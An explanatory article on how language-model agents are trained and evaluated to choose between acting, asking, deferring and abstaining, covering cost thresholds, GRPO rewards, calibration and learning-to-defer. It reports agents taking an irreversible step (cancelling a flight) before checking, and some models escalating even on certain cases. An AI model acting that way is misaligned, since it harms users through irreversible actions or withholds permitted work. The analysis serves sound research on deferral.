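# How AI agents are trained to choose between acting and deferring to humans

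## What does it mean for an agent to act, ask, defer or abstain?

A language-model agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks over several steps on someone's behalf. It may edit files, send messages or spend money. At each step it can go ahead alone or involve a person, and developers can train it to make that choice much as they train a model to write code.

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent told to cancel an outbound flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. The agent cancels the flight, then searches for a replacement and finds nothing suitable. It accurately reports that the rebooking failed, but the traveller now has no flight.

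Just before the cancellation, the agent had four options. Acting means carrying out its own decision without consulting anyone, which is what it did. Asking means requesting missing information, such as whether an aisle seat would do, while keeping control of the task. Deferring means handing the decision itself to a person or a stronger system, such as a travel desk clerk, who would then decide whether to give up the old seat. Abstaining means withholding the action, whether or not anyone else takes over. In this case, the agent would have left the old booking alone and explained why.

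Asking and deferring are easy to confuse because both interrupt someone. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by who holds control afterwards, and links the choice to the kind of uncertainty involved. If the traveller's wish is ambiguous, only the traveller can clarify it. If the agent lacks a fact, such as whether the fare is refundable, the traveller may not know it either, so the agent does better to look it up or pass the case to someone who knows.

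Researchers use these words differently. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) uses "implement" for acting and "escalate" for deferring. Liu and colleagues count a request for clarification as a form of abstention. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses "informed abstention" to cover clarification, a limited check and a handoff to a human. One group's abstention rate can therefore include clarifying questions that another group would count separately.

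### Why agents differ from question answering

Most earlier research on abstention in language models concerned question answering, where the model answers or declines once, and the worst outcome is a wrong answer that the user can still discard. An agent instead makes a sequence of choices. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju observe that every tool call contains an implicit decision not to escalate. The agent usually makes this decision without saying so. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out that when an agent fills a gap with a guess, it leaves no log of the assumption, yet its later steps build on it.

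An agent may also discover a reason to stop only midway through a task. It can't tell from the traveller's request that the next flight has no window seats, so it has to search to find out. Liu and colleagues also recorded a version in which the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. That problem was visible before the first tool call, yet several agents cancelled the flight before mentioning it. They could have caught the contradiction by reading carefully, but an agent could only learn about the window seats in time by checking before it committed itself.

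Some actions cannot be undone. An agent can safely repeat a search for seats because a search only reads information, but if it cancels a booking, someone else may take the old seat within minutes. Lin and colleagues conclude that deferral is most valuable before an irreversible step and tends to lose value as side effects accumulate. A clerk who receives the case after the cancellation has a harder problem and fewer ways to solve it. Waiting also has some value, since a quick search might show that there are plenty of seats and no need to disturb anyone. An agent therefore has to decide when to defer as well as whether to, and this question of timing has no real counterpart in question answering.

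### Policies, imitation and reward

Researchers describe an agent's behaviour as a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Given the travel request, a policy might give 70 per cent to cancelling at once, 20 per cent to searching first, and 10 per cent to asking or deferring. In a language model, all of these actions, including tool calls, are pieces of text, and the model's numerical parameters determine how probable each piece is. Training changes these probabilities by adjusting the parameters.

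Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does this by imitation. Developers collect example outputs, written by people or by another model, and adjust the model's parameters to make that text more probable in the same context. If the examples show an agent searching before it cancels, the trained model will tend to do the same. SFT can teach a behaviour that the model rarely produced before. But plain SFT doesn't account for consequences, so it trains the model to imitate a needless deferral as strongly as one that saved a booking.

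In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts. A program, a person or another model gives each attempt a numerical reward, and the algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more probable. Nobody has to write out the correct behaviour in advance. However, the reward has to reflect everything the developer cares about, because the algorithm optimises nothing else.

A reward means little without something to compare it with. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an RL method that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, samples a group of attempts at the same prompt from the model and compares their rewards. It calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation (a measure of spread). Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable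 and those with a negative advantage less probable.

Suppose a correct rebooking earns a reward of 1, a deferral earns 0.5 and cancelling the wrong flight earns 0. In a group of four attempts, one rebooks correctly, two defer and one cancels the wrong flight. The average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.35, so the advantages are +1.41 for the correct rebooking, 0 for each deferral and −1.41 for the error. Training on this group leaves the model roughly as likely to defer as before. If three attempts instead cancel the wrong flight and one defers, the average falls to 0.125 and the deferral has an advantage of +1.73. Whether GRPO encourages deferral on a given prompt thus depends on how well the model's other attempts went. If all four attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

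Basic GRPO also applies one advantage to the whole attempt. If an agent searches sensibly but later makes a mistake that spoils the attempt, training makes both the search and the mistake less likely. This is a drawback when attempts run to dozens of steps.

Training on reward alone can move a model far from where it began, sometimes into behaviour that scores well but is useless. Developers therefore often add a KL anchor, a penalty that grows as the trained model's output probabilities drift from the starting model's. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. If a model begins by acting 90 per cent of the time and deferring 10 per cent, moving to an even split gives a divergence of 0.51 (using natural logarithms), and moving to 99 per cent deferral gives 2.22. The developer multiplies the divergence by a chosen weight and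 subtracts the result from the objective.

The anchor keeps the model close to its starting behavior, whether that behavior was good or bad. If the starting model defers only once in a thousand cases, deferring half the time already means a divergence of 2.76. Such a model will also rarely produce a deferral for RL to reward.

### Calibration and coverage

A good choice between acting and deferring depends on some estimate of how likely the agent is to be right. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80 per cent of the decisions it makes with 80 per cent confidence turn out correct. But calibration alone is not enough for deciding when to defer. Lin and colleagues note that a model that is right 70 per cent of the time and reports 70 per cent confidence on every case is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence does not help identify which cases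 to hand over.

Coverage is the share of cases the agent handles itself. Suppose an agent would get 20 of 100 bookings wrong if it handled them all. It passes the 30 it is least confident about to a clerk, including 15 of the 20 it would have got wrong. Coverage is then 70 per cent, and the agent makes 5 errors in 70 bookings, or about 7 per cent. If it had picked the 30 at random, it would have made about 14 errors in the remaining 70, the same 20 per cent error rate as before. Lower coverage reduces the error rate only if the agent tends to be less confident about hard cases than easy ones. Where to set the confidence cut-off depends on the cost of errors and of human time.

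An agent's confidence in each step of a task is not enough to work out its chance of completing the whole task. In an example from Lin and colleagues, two steps both succeed if a coin lands heads and both fail if it lands tails. An agent that reports 50 per cent confidence at each step is perfectly calibrated, and multiplying the two figures suggests a 25 per cent chance of finishing the task, but the true chance is 50 per cent. If instead the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, the reports are still perfectly calibrated, but the task can never succeed. A booking agent faces the same problem whenever cancelling and rebooking depend on the same airline system.

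### Why ordinary training favours guessing

Much of ordinary training and testing gives a model little reason to defer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) analyse grading that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, abstaining is never the best response, because even a guess with a 1 per cent chance of being right has a higher expected score. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined used this kind of grading.

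The same arithmetic applies to RL when the reward is 1 for success and 0 for everything else. In GRPO, a deferral that earns 0 can never exceed its group's average reward, so training either discourages it exactly as strongly as an error or has no effect on it. Vempala (2025), in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argues that penalising "I don't know" as heavily as a mistake destroys the calibration a model had before this stage of training.

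Agent benchmarks can give the same score to very different behavior. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian write that the grader for AgentBench's database tasks compares the final state of a table with the correct one, so an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number earns the same score as one that looked it up. They also cite Kapoor and colleagues' observation that graders for web agents give a zero both for leaking a customer's card number and for declining to act.

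Kalai and colleagues prove a result about incentives. How closely a particular model follows those incentives has to be tested, and a developer can change the incentives by changing the reward.

### From the reject option to agents

The idea of letting a machine decline is much older than language models. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, trace it to Chow's 1970 work on the reject option, which lets a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) refuse a case for a fixed penalty. Selective classification, a related approach, limits how often the classifier may refuse instead of penalizing each refusal. Neither approach models whoever handles the refused cases.

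In work on learning to defer, Madras and colleagues in 2018, and then Mozannar and Sontag, made the human expert's accuracy part of what the system learns from. Mozannar and Sontag treat deferral as one more category the classifier can choose, and they train the classifier together with the rule that decides who handles each case. In their example, the data contain two groups, the expert is always right about the larger one, and the classifier can draw only a straight line between categories. A classifier trained alone tries to fit both groups and will probably fit neither, but one trained jointly with the deferral rule can leave the larger group to the expert and learn the smaller one properly. Research on classifiers of this kind continues, for example in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026).

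Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model-based Human-Agent Collaboration for Complex Task Solving*, were early in applying RL to the same question for language-model agents. They trained one language model to decide, at each step, whether a person or a second model should take that step. The reward was task success minus a penalty for each human intervention, and raising the penalty made the model call on people less often. They scored each choice by its reward minus the average reward of the available alternatives, a comparison similar to GRPO's. They also trained a version by imitation, which earned high rewards on the training tasks but did poorly on new ones.

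Their evidence is limited because the tasks were answering questions and writing database queries, where mistakes had no consequences as serious as a cancelled flight. Human labour was also expensive, so most of the experiments used another language model, GPT-4, in place of a person, as later researchers have often done.

Lin and colleagues found almost no work on uncertainty in agents from before 2024. Many studies appeared in 2025, and the number grew quickly in 2026. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju connect their study to older work on selective prediction and learning to defer. That work starts with a classifier that reports a probability for every category. They cannot use this starting point unchanged, because a language-model agent has to form its own estimate of whether it is right and then weigh that estimate against the drawbacks of acting and of escalating.

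## When is deferring the right choice, and how is its cost expressed?

Whether an agent's estimated chance of being right is high enough to act on depends on the cost of an error and the cost of deferring. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju write c_l for the deferral cost, meaning the labour of whoever takes over, and c_w for the error cost, which they assume is larger. In their model, a correct action costs nothing, and the person who takes over is never wrong because they define the right decision as the one this person prefers.

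If the agent has a chance p of being right, it will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_w. Deferring costs c_l whatever happens. Acting is therefore no more expensive than deferring when (1 − p) × c_w is at most c_l. Rearranging this gives the rule:

act only if p ≥ 1 − c_l/c_w

The cost ratio R is c_w divided by c_l, so the threshold is also 1 − 1/R. Suppose that cancelling the wrong flight costs a traveller four times as much as a few minutes of a travel clerk's time. Then R is 4 and the threshold is 75 per cent. If one deferral counts as one unit of cost, the comparison looks like this:

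| Chance of being right | Expected cost of acting | Cost of deferring | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.40 × 4 = 1.6 | 1 | Defer |
| 75% | 0.25 × 4 = 1.0 | 1 | Either |
| 90% | 0.10 × 4 = 0.4 | 1 | Act |

As R increases, the threshold rises steeply at first and then flattens. It is 50 per cent when R is 2, 90 per cent when R is 10 and 98 per cent when R is 50. At the high end, the agent has to tell a 97 per cent chance from a 99 per cent one, and a developer would need hundreds of examples to check whether it can.

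DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that 1 − c_l/c_w is the only threshold that minimises expected cost, provided the agent's estimates are perfectly calibrated. In practice, nearby thresholds can work equally well. For example, if no case has a chance between 70 and 80 per cent, every threshold in that range leads to the same decisions.

This is Chow's rule from 1970 in different notation. Chow's rule assigns a loss of 1 to an error and c to refusing a case, so the classifier predicts only if its most likely category has a probability above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the threshold is 80 per cent. A classifier can follow the rule without exact probabilities, because the decision depends only on whether the highest probability is above the threshold. In this example, it would predict at either 88 or 96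 per cent.

### The same rule written as a score

Benchmarks and RL rewards usually express the trade-off in points. A common scheme gives +1 for a right answer, −k for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the probability of being right is p, the expected score for answering is p − k(1 − p), which is positive when p exceeds k/(1 + k). *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) derives this threshold and uses it to train a model, as described below. A penalty of 3 gives a threshold of 75 per cent, the same as a cost ratio of 4.

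An agent that abstains when it would have been right loses one point, and an agent that is wrong instead of right loses k + 1 points, so R = k + 1. Developers can easily confuse R with k. One who decides that errors are four times as bad as deferrals and sets the penalty k to 4 will get a threshold of 80 per cent instead of the intended 75.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) gives a more general form of Chow's rule, with separate costs for being right, being wrong and refusing. The threshold then depends on the extra cost of refusing (compared with being right) divided by the extra cost of an error (again compared with being right). Adding the same amount to all three costs, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, changes nothing. For example, these three reward schemes all imply a threshold of 75 per cent:

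| Right | Wrong | Abstain or defer |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | −3 | 0 |
| 0 | −4 | −1 |
| +1 | 0 | +0.75 |

Basic GRPO produces the same training under all of these schemes, because the shifts and rescalings that separate the rows cancel out when it calculates advantages. A developer who swaps an error penalty for the matching abstention reward therefore doesn't change the training.

The threshold applies to an agent that always picks the option with the higher expected score, but RL might not produce such an agent. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that once a model has nearly stopped answering, every penalty has the same effect under GRPO as a penalty of 1.

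### What a biased self-estimate costs

Suppose a wrong action costs four times as much as a deferral (R = 4), so an agent should act only when its chance of being right is above 75 per cent. An agent that always overestimates this chance by 10 percentage points acts whenever the true chance is above 65 per cent. If it acts on a case with a 70 per cent chance, the expected cost is 1.2 deferrals, while handing the case over would have cost 1. An agent that always underestimates its chance by 10 points defers too often. It hands over a case with an 80 per cent chance at a cost of 1, when acting would have had an expected cost of 0.8.

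DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that, at the optimal threshold, expected cost rises with the size of such a bias in either direction. They don't say how fast, since that depends on the mix of cases. If the cases are spread evenly between a 50 and a 100 per cent chance of success and R is 4, an unbiased agent's average cost per case is equal to 0.75 deferrals. A 10-point bias raises this to 0.79 and a 20-point bias to 0.91. Doubling the bias quadruples the added cost, because the agent makes more wrong choices and the additional ones are worse.

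A developer who knew the size of a constant bias in confidence could cancel it by moving the threshold, but errors usually vary from one kind of case to another, which makes them harder to correct. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) credits Fumera and colleagues with showing that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are significantly wrong. They proposed using a separate threshold for each category.

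*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) studies a small language model that can hand over to a larger one partway through an answer. Shaikh proves that the calibration of the small model's estimate limits its excess cost, and concludes that improving this estimate matters more than refining the decision rule. Cases in which the model is confident but wrong do the most damage, because no reasonable threshold will catch them.

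### When the expert can be wrong

People make mistakes too. Let e be the chance that the expert is right, and suppose the expert's errors cost the same as the agent's. Deferring now costs c_l plus an expected (1 − e) × c_w, so the agent should defer when

p < e − c_l/c_w

If the clerk is right 90 per cent of the time and R = 4, the threshold falls from 75 to 65 per cent. An agent with a 70 per cent chance of being right should now act, because acting has an expected cost of 1.2 and deferring has an expected cost of 1.4 (1 for the clerk's time plus 0.4 for the clerk's possible mistake). Shaikh derives the same formula for handing over at the last step of an answer. At earlier steps the threshold is slightly higher, because handing over also saves the remaining computation.

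Shaikh assumes that the larger model's accuracy does not depend on what the smaller one has seen. This is often false, because cases that are hard for the agent tend to be hard for everyone. Suppose the clerk is right 90 per cent of the time overall but only 60 per cent of the time on complicated multi-airline bookings. The threshold for those bookings is 35 per cent, so an agent with a 50 per cent chance of getting one right should handle it alone. If the threshold were based on the clerk's overall accuracy, the agent would defer to someone only 10 percentage points more likely to succeed.

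Mozannar and Sontag therefore make the comparison case by case. If deferral itself has no cost, the system should defer exactly when the expert is at least as likely to be right about this input as the classifier's best guess. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) presents the same rule and raises the question of how a person could beat a classifier that already knows the true probabilities. Mozannar and Sontag answer that the expert may have information the classifier lacks. For example, a clerk might know from earlier conversations that the traveller would rather arrive late than sit in an aisle seat, which no amount of training on the booking request would reveal.

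The calculation for asking a question is similar, except that the agent still makes the decision. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil et al., 2026) considers systems that can get advice, at a cost, before someone decides. It shows that advice is worth getting exactly when it is expected to reduce the cost of errors by more than the advice itself costs. When R is 4, a question to the traveller that would cut the agent's chance of error from 40 to 10 per cent saves 1.2 units, so it is worth asking at a cost of 1. If the agent abstains and nobody takes over, c_l has to represent the value of the task left undone.

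### Learning the rule from examples

A developer rarely knows p and e for each case. Learning to defer estimates them indirectly from past examples that record the input, the right answer and the expert's answer. Mozannar and Sontag start from the loss of the whole system, a number that training tries to reduce. If the classifier handles an example, the loss is 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right. If it defers, the loss is 1 when the expert is wrong and 0 when the expert is right, plus an optional penalty for using the expert's time, which can vary from case to case.

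Neural networks can't be trained directly on this loss. They learn through small changes to their parameters, each in a direction that slightly reduces the loss, but the deferral loss changes only when a decision flips. If "act" scores 0.60 and "defer" scores 0.40, raising the "defer" score to 0.41 changes neither the decision nor the loss, so the loss gives the learning algorithm no direction for changing the parameters. Searching through the possible combinations of decisions instead is computationally intractable for all but the simplest models.

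Researchers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute that responds to small changes. A poorly chosen surrogate can reward the wrong behaviour. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it, with unlimited data and no restriction on the model, also minimises the loss the developer cares about.

Mozannar and Sontag proposed the first consistent surrogate for deferral with more than two categories. Their network scores each possible answer and the option to defer, then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. Training raises the correct answer's share on every example, and also raises deferral's share when the expert was right.

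Suppose a system must pick one of three replacement flights, which have a 60, 30 and 10 per cent chance of being the one the traveller wants, and the expert picks correctly 80 per cent of the time. After perfect training, the shares for the three flights and deferral are in the ratio 60:30:10:80. Deferral has the largest share, at 44 per cent, so the system defers. If the expert is right only half the time, the ratio becomes 60:30:10:50 and the system picks the first flight. In general, the system defers exactly when the expert is more likely to be right than the best answer is, and this rule also minimises the expected original loss.

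A surrogate loss can easily lose consistency. Montreuil and colleagues analyse a natural-looking surrogate that multiplies a loss for choosing an expert by a loss for choosing whether to buy advice. In their example, one expert costs 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, while another costs 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without advice. One version of the surrogate scores each expert at twice the square root of the product of the two costs, which is 0.60 for the first and 0.40 for the second. A system trained on it picks the second expert, which has the lower score, and so incurs a cost of 0.20 instead of 0.10. The first expert scores worse only because its cost with advice is high, even though the best choice doesn't involve buying advice.

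Consistency also guarantees little for a model of limited size. In *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) report that Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate can miss a perfect solution even when the model can represent it. They construct surrogates that avoid this failure and are consistent in the original sense. Some of these work for any deferral cost, including a combination of a fee for the expert's time and a weighted penalty for the expert's errors.

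Language-model agents mostly don't learn through these surrogates because their decisions are pieces of text. RL can handle the flat steps in the loss without them, since the average cost over many sampled attempts changes smoothly with the policy's probabilities. The developer can therefore put the costs directly in the reward. The remaining difficulty is getting sampled attempts that carry enough information to learn from.

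### Deferring in the middle of a task

So far each case has involved one decision, but an agent can also wait and see. Take the flight booking again, with R = 4 and a 60 per cent chance that the next flight has a window seat. The rebooking succeeds if there is a seat and fails if there isn't. Suppose also that once the old booking is gone, a clerk can rescue only half of the failed cases. The expected costs are then as follows:

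| Plan | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Cancel and never involve anyone | 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 |
| Cancel, then defer if there is no seat | 0.4 × (1 + 0.5 × 4) = 1.2 |
| Defer at once | 1.0 |
| Search first, defer only if there is no seat | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 |

A deferral takes one unit of the clerk's time in every plan, but it achieves less after the cancellation. The best plan involves the clerk less often than deferring at once, because a free search settles most cases. An agent that compared only acting now with deferring now would defer at once and use more than twice as much of the clerk's time as it needed to.

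Shaikh treats this as an optimal-stopping problem, in which the agent must decide when to stop gathering evidence and commit. The solution works backwards from the final step, comparing the cost of handing over at each point with the expected cost of carrying on and choosing well later. Waiting helps because the agent can act differently depending on what it learns, even though its confidence doesn't rise on average. In the flight example, the search leaves the agent certain of success 60 per cent of the time and certain of failure the rest, which averages out to the 60 per cent it started with.

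Under some simplifying assumptions, Shaikh proves that the best policy hands over to a larger model whenever confidence falls to a threshold, and that this threshold changes from step to step. The theory assumes that the larger model is equally likely to succeed whether it takes over early or late, so it leaves out the damage the agent can do before handing over. Shaikh's first test on real models used a pair of coding models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and kept the threshold constant, so it did not test the changing threshold.

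Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReDAct* that, in text-based simulated environments, a single action such as stepping onto a lava tile can ruin a whole episode, making it useless to defer at the next step. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (2021) accounts for this with a rule that compares, at each step, the long-term outcome of deferring now with that of deferring at the next step. A system following this rule can defer before anything has gone wrong.

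Waiting can close off an option. *When to Commit and When to Defer* (2026), which uses "defer" to mean postponing a decision rather than handing it over, distinguishes actions that will still be available later from those that expire. Under the conditions of its model, waiting is at least as good as taking an action that will still be available at the next stage, so only an expiring action can justify committing early. For example, an agent can usually cancel a booking an hour from now, but the last window seat may be gone by then, which is a reason to reserve the seat first if the airline allows it.

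The same chance of failure can call for different decisions. Lin and colleagues give the example of opening the wrong file, which an agent can easily reverse, and sending an email to the wrong recipient, which it can't. They adopt a measure from Zhang and colleagues called intervention advantage, which is the expected benefit of stepping in now minus the expected benefit of letting the agent continue. Chow's rule is the special case in which abstaining is the only way to intervene and always has the same payoff. Outside that case, a threshold on risk alone can flag a task that nobody can save while missing a slightly safer one that a quick question would fix.

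When the steps are separate, differing stakes are easy to handle. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) explains that Chow's rule still works when the cost of refusing, c(x), depends on the input x, and the threshold becomes 1 − c(x). Suppose a deferral costs 1, opening the wrong file costs 0.5 and misdirecting an email costs 20. The agent should then never defer before opening a file, and should send the email without deferring only if it is at least 95 per cent sure of the address.

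### Ways of expressing the cost

All of these rules take the costs as given, but DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju acknowledge that error and review costs may be uncertain in practice or vary with context. A developer who has settled on numbers must still decide where to put them, which determines what anyone can adjust after training.

| How the cost is expressed | What can change after training | Can stakes differ between actions? |
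|---|---|---|
| Fixed error or deferral penalty in the reward | Nothing without retraining or switching models | Only if the training reward priced the actions differently |
| Ratio stated in the prompt | The ratio, at every request | Yes, if the prompt gives a ratio for each kind of action |
| Numerical input varied during training | The number, most safely within the range used in training | Yes, if the system supplies a new number for each action |
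| Reward for abstaining | Nothing without retraining | Only if the reward varied by action during training |
| Penalty per useless question | Nothing without retraining | Only through other parts of the reward, since this prices questions and not errors |
| Limit on the number or rate of deferrals | The limit, if a threshold outside the model enforces it | Not with a single threshold for every action |

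The simplest option is to train a model with a fixed penalty for wrong answers, and the model then needs no extra information when it is in use. But each penalty produces a model suited to only one level of risk. He and colleagues cite TruthRL, which sets the penalty to 1 and so aims for a confidence threshold of 50 per cent in every application, and Reinforced Hesitation, which trains a separate model for each penalty. A hospital and a games company could share such a model only if they agreed on how serious mistakes are.

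A reward for abstaining has the same limitation. If a right answer earns +1 and a wrong one earns nothing, an abstention reward of 0.75 fixes the confidence threshold for answering at 75 per cent. *TIAR* (2026) varies the abstention reward by question, according to how often the model's own attempts succeed, but the user still cannot adjust it after training.

The prompt can state how much worse a mistake is than deferring. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tell the model in one sentence that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating. Kalai and colleagues propose a similar instruction for benchmarks, which tells the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a target t, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. A mistake therefore loses 3 points at a 75 per cent target and 9 points at a 90 per cent target. Answering only when confidence exceeds the target is best whatever the target is,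 so a single model could in principle serve all users.

For an agent, the prompt could list different ratios for searching, spending money and sending messages. This is the easiest way to account for different stakes, and an operator can revise the list in seconds. But the list doesn't change the model's incentives by itself. The model has to weigh each ratio against its own chance of being right, and ordinary training may never have rewarded it for that.

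Developers can supply that missing incentive by putting a different number in each training prompt and changing the reward to match. An earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues failed. The model made errors at about the same rate whatever the target, which they attributed to noise from training on many targets at once.

He and colleagues found a more specific cause in GRPO. Suppose three attempts out of four are right and one is wrong. The wrong answer earns −1 with a 50 per cent target and −9 with a 90 per cent target. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the wrong answer's advantage is −1.73 in both cases, so the effect of the larger penalty is lost. Only groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions preserve some of it, and these groups were rare and became rarer during training.

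The RLEC method subtracts the average but leaves out the division. The advantages of the wrong answer become −1.5 and −7.5, so the target matters again. But the penalty grows without limit as the target approaches 100 per cent, so a few groups with high targets can dominate training. RLEC therefore gradually scales down all the rewards at high targets together as training proceeds, which leaves the threshold unchanged.

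He and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 30,000 mathematics and general-knowledge questions, mostly with targets drawn evenly from 0 to 90 per cent. Across eight benchmarks, raising the target from 10 to 90 per cent increased the model's abstention rate from about 19 to 49 per cent and its accuracy on the questions it answered from about 68 to 81 per cent. Models trained with a fixed penalty, or with Wu and colleagues' method, hardly changed as the target rose.

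So one model can learn to respond to the target it is given, but it has not learned to meet that target exactly. When the target was at least 90 per cent accuracy, its answers were right only 81 per cent of the time on average. The target can therefore be used to adjust the model's behaviour, but not to guarantee its accuracy. The experiment also used only single questions with one target each. An agent whose task includes both a low-stakes search and a high-stakes payment would need the right target at each step, which the experiment did not test.

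**Penalties for useless questions.** A reward can also subtract points only when a question turns out not to help. This deters questions less than penalising every question does. Suppose a useful answer prevents an error that would lose 4 points, and a useless question loses 1 point. Asking is worthwhile when it has more than a 20 per cent chance of helping, compared with 25 per cent if every question loses 1 point.

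Penalizing only useless questions differs little from penalizing every question when most questions are useless, but differs a lot when most are useful. An agent whose questions always help can ask as many as it likes without penalty, even though answering them still takes a person's time. This penalty therefore suits developers who mainly want to avoid useless questions, and it requires a grader that can tell which questions were useless.

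Organisations that know how much human attention they have, but not what it is worth, can cap the share of cases the agent hands over and let the cap determine the deferral threshold. Piatrashyn and colleagues do this with a small model that defers individual steps to a larger one. They choose a target for the average number of deferrals per episode, run the small model on 100 practice episodes and pick the uncertainty threshold that comes closest to the target. Changing the target later requires a new threshold but no retraining. The actual number of deferrals differs slightly from the target because the larger model's interventions lead the small model into situations that didn't occur in the practice episodes.

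A limit on deferrals and a fixed penalty for each deferral have different effects when the work changes. An agent that may defer 30 cases in 100 still defers 30 when an unusually hard batch arrives, so it keeps riskier cases than before. With a fixed penalty, it would defer more of them, whether or not anyone was free to take them. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) takes an approach between the two, making the decision depend on the expert's queue as well as on the model's reliability.

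Limits on consulting experts can also apply during training. Standard methods need every expert's answer to every training example, which is expensive when the experts are people or large models. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) matched the accuracy of the standard approach with fewer than 40 per cent of the usual expert queries. Their method reduces the cost of training but doesn't limit how often the trained system defers.

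*Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) caps the share of missed opportunities, meaning cases where help would have materially improved the result but the agent went ahead alone. Within that cap, the agent asks for help as rarely as possible. If help would have turned a wrong answer into a right one in 50 cases, a cap of 10 per cent allows the agent to miss at most 5 of them. The paper proves that the best policy is to ask for help when the probability that it would improve the result is above a threshold. An agent that is very unsure should therefore still proceed alone if its helper is unlikely to do any better.

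The agent learns whether help was worthwhile only when it receives help, so the algorithm also requests help in a small random share of the cases where it expects none to be needed, and uses the results to adjust its threshold. It runs as a layer around an existing agent, so an operator can change the cap without retraining anything. In tests with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on medical diagnosis, database queries, household planning and mathematics, the algorithm asked for help substantially less often than the model did on its own, and it missed no more of the cases where help mattered. But it gives every request for help equal weight, and it treats all missed opportunities the same, whether the resulting error affects a household plan or a diagnosis.

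## How well do agents choose without special training?

A model that hasn't been trained to weigh errors against deferrals still has to act or defer, so in effect it has a threshold for choosing between them. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this threshold in eight models from four families. The models predicted real outcomes: whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a person would rate higher.

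Each trial had two turns. In the first, the model read a case and a hint from a simple statistical model, for example that lenders approved 91 per cent of applicants with credit scores above 700, and made a prediction. In the second, it saw its prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate. Because the hint showed the model how likely the prediction was to be right, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju could plot how often each model escalated at each level of accuracy. They fitted a straight line to each model's points and took the accuracy at which the line crossed 50 per cent escalation as that model's implicit threshold.

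| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio R that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None |

The last column is R = 1/(1 − threshold). A threshold over 100 per cent means the fitted line stays above 50 per cent escalation even for predictions certain to be right, which no cost ratio could justify.

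The prompts in these trials did not specify how bad an error was compared with a deferral, so most of the thresholds would suit some user. But a user could not have guessed them. A company that replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano would go from an agent that behaves as if an error is twice as bad as a deferral to one that behaves as if it is eleven times as bad. Model size would not have helped the user guess either, because the larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, while the larger of the two GPT-5 models was less cautious.

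The straight line is a crude summary. Every model escalated less overall as accuracy rose, but several escalated more often at some higher accuracy levels than at lower ones.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also ran the cases without hints to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. If a model escalated 30 per cent of the time without a hint, they took its estimate to be the stated accuracy at which it had escalated 30 per cent of the time with one. By this measure, models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini appeared well calibrated on average, with an estimate of 80 per cent against a true accuracy of 78 per cent. But it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 percentage points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 points on toxic comments, so no single adjustment to its threshold would fix both errors. The method is indirect,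 since it assumes that a model responds to its own uncertainty as it does to an accuracy figure in the prompt.

### Recognising when not to act

Agents at work are rarely told the odds and have to notice for themselves that something is wrong. The AgentAbstain benchmark, the source of the cancelled-flight example, tests this with 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated software environments. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail, which determines whether the agent should do the job. In one pair, the agent has to check that a policy document is the approved 2024 version and then write a briefing from it. In the version where the agent should stop, the file's own data give the year as 2024, but the official register gives 2025.

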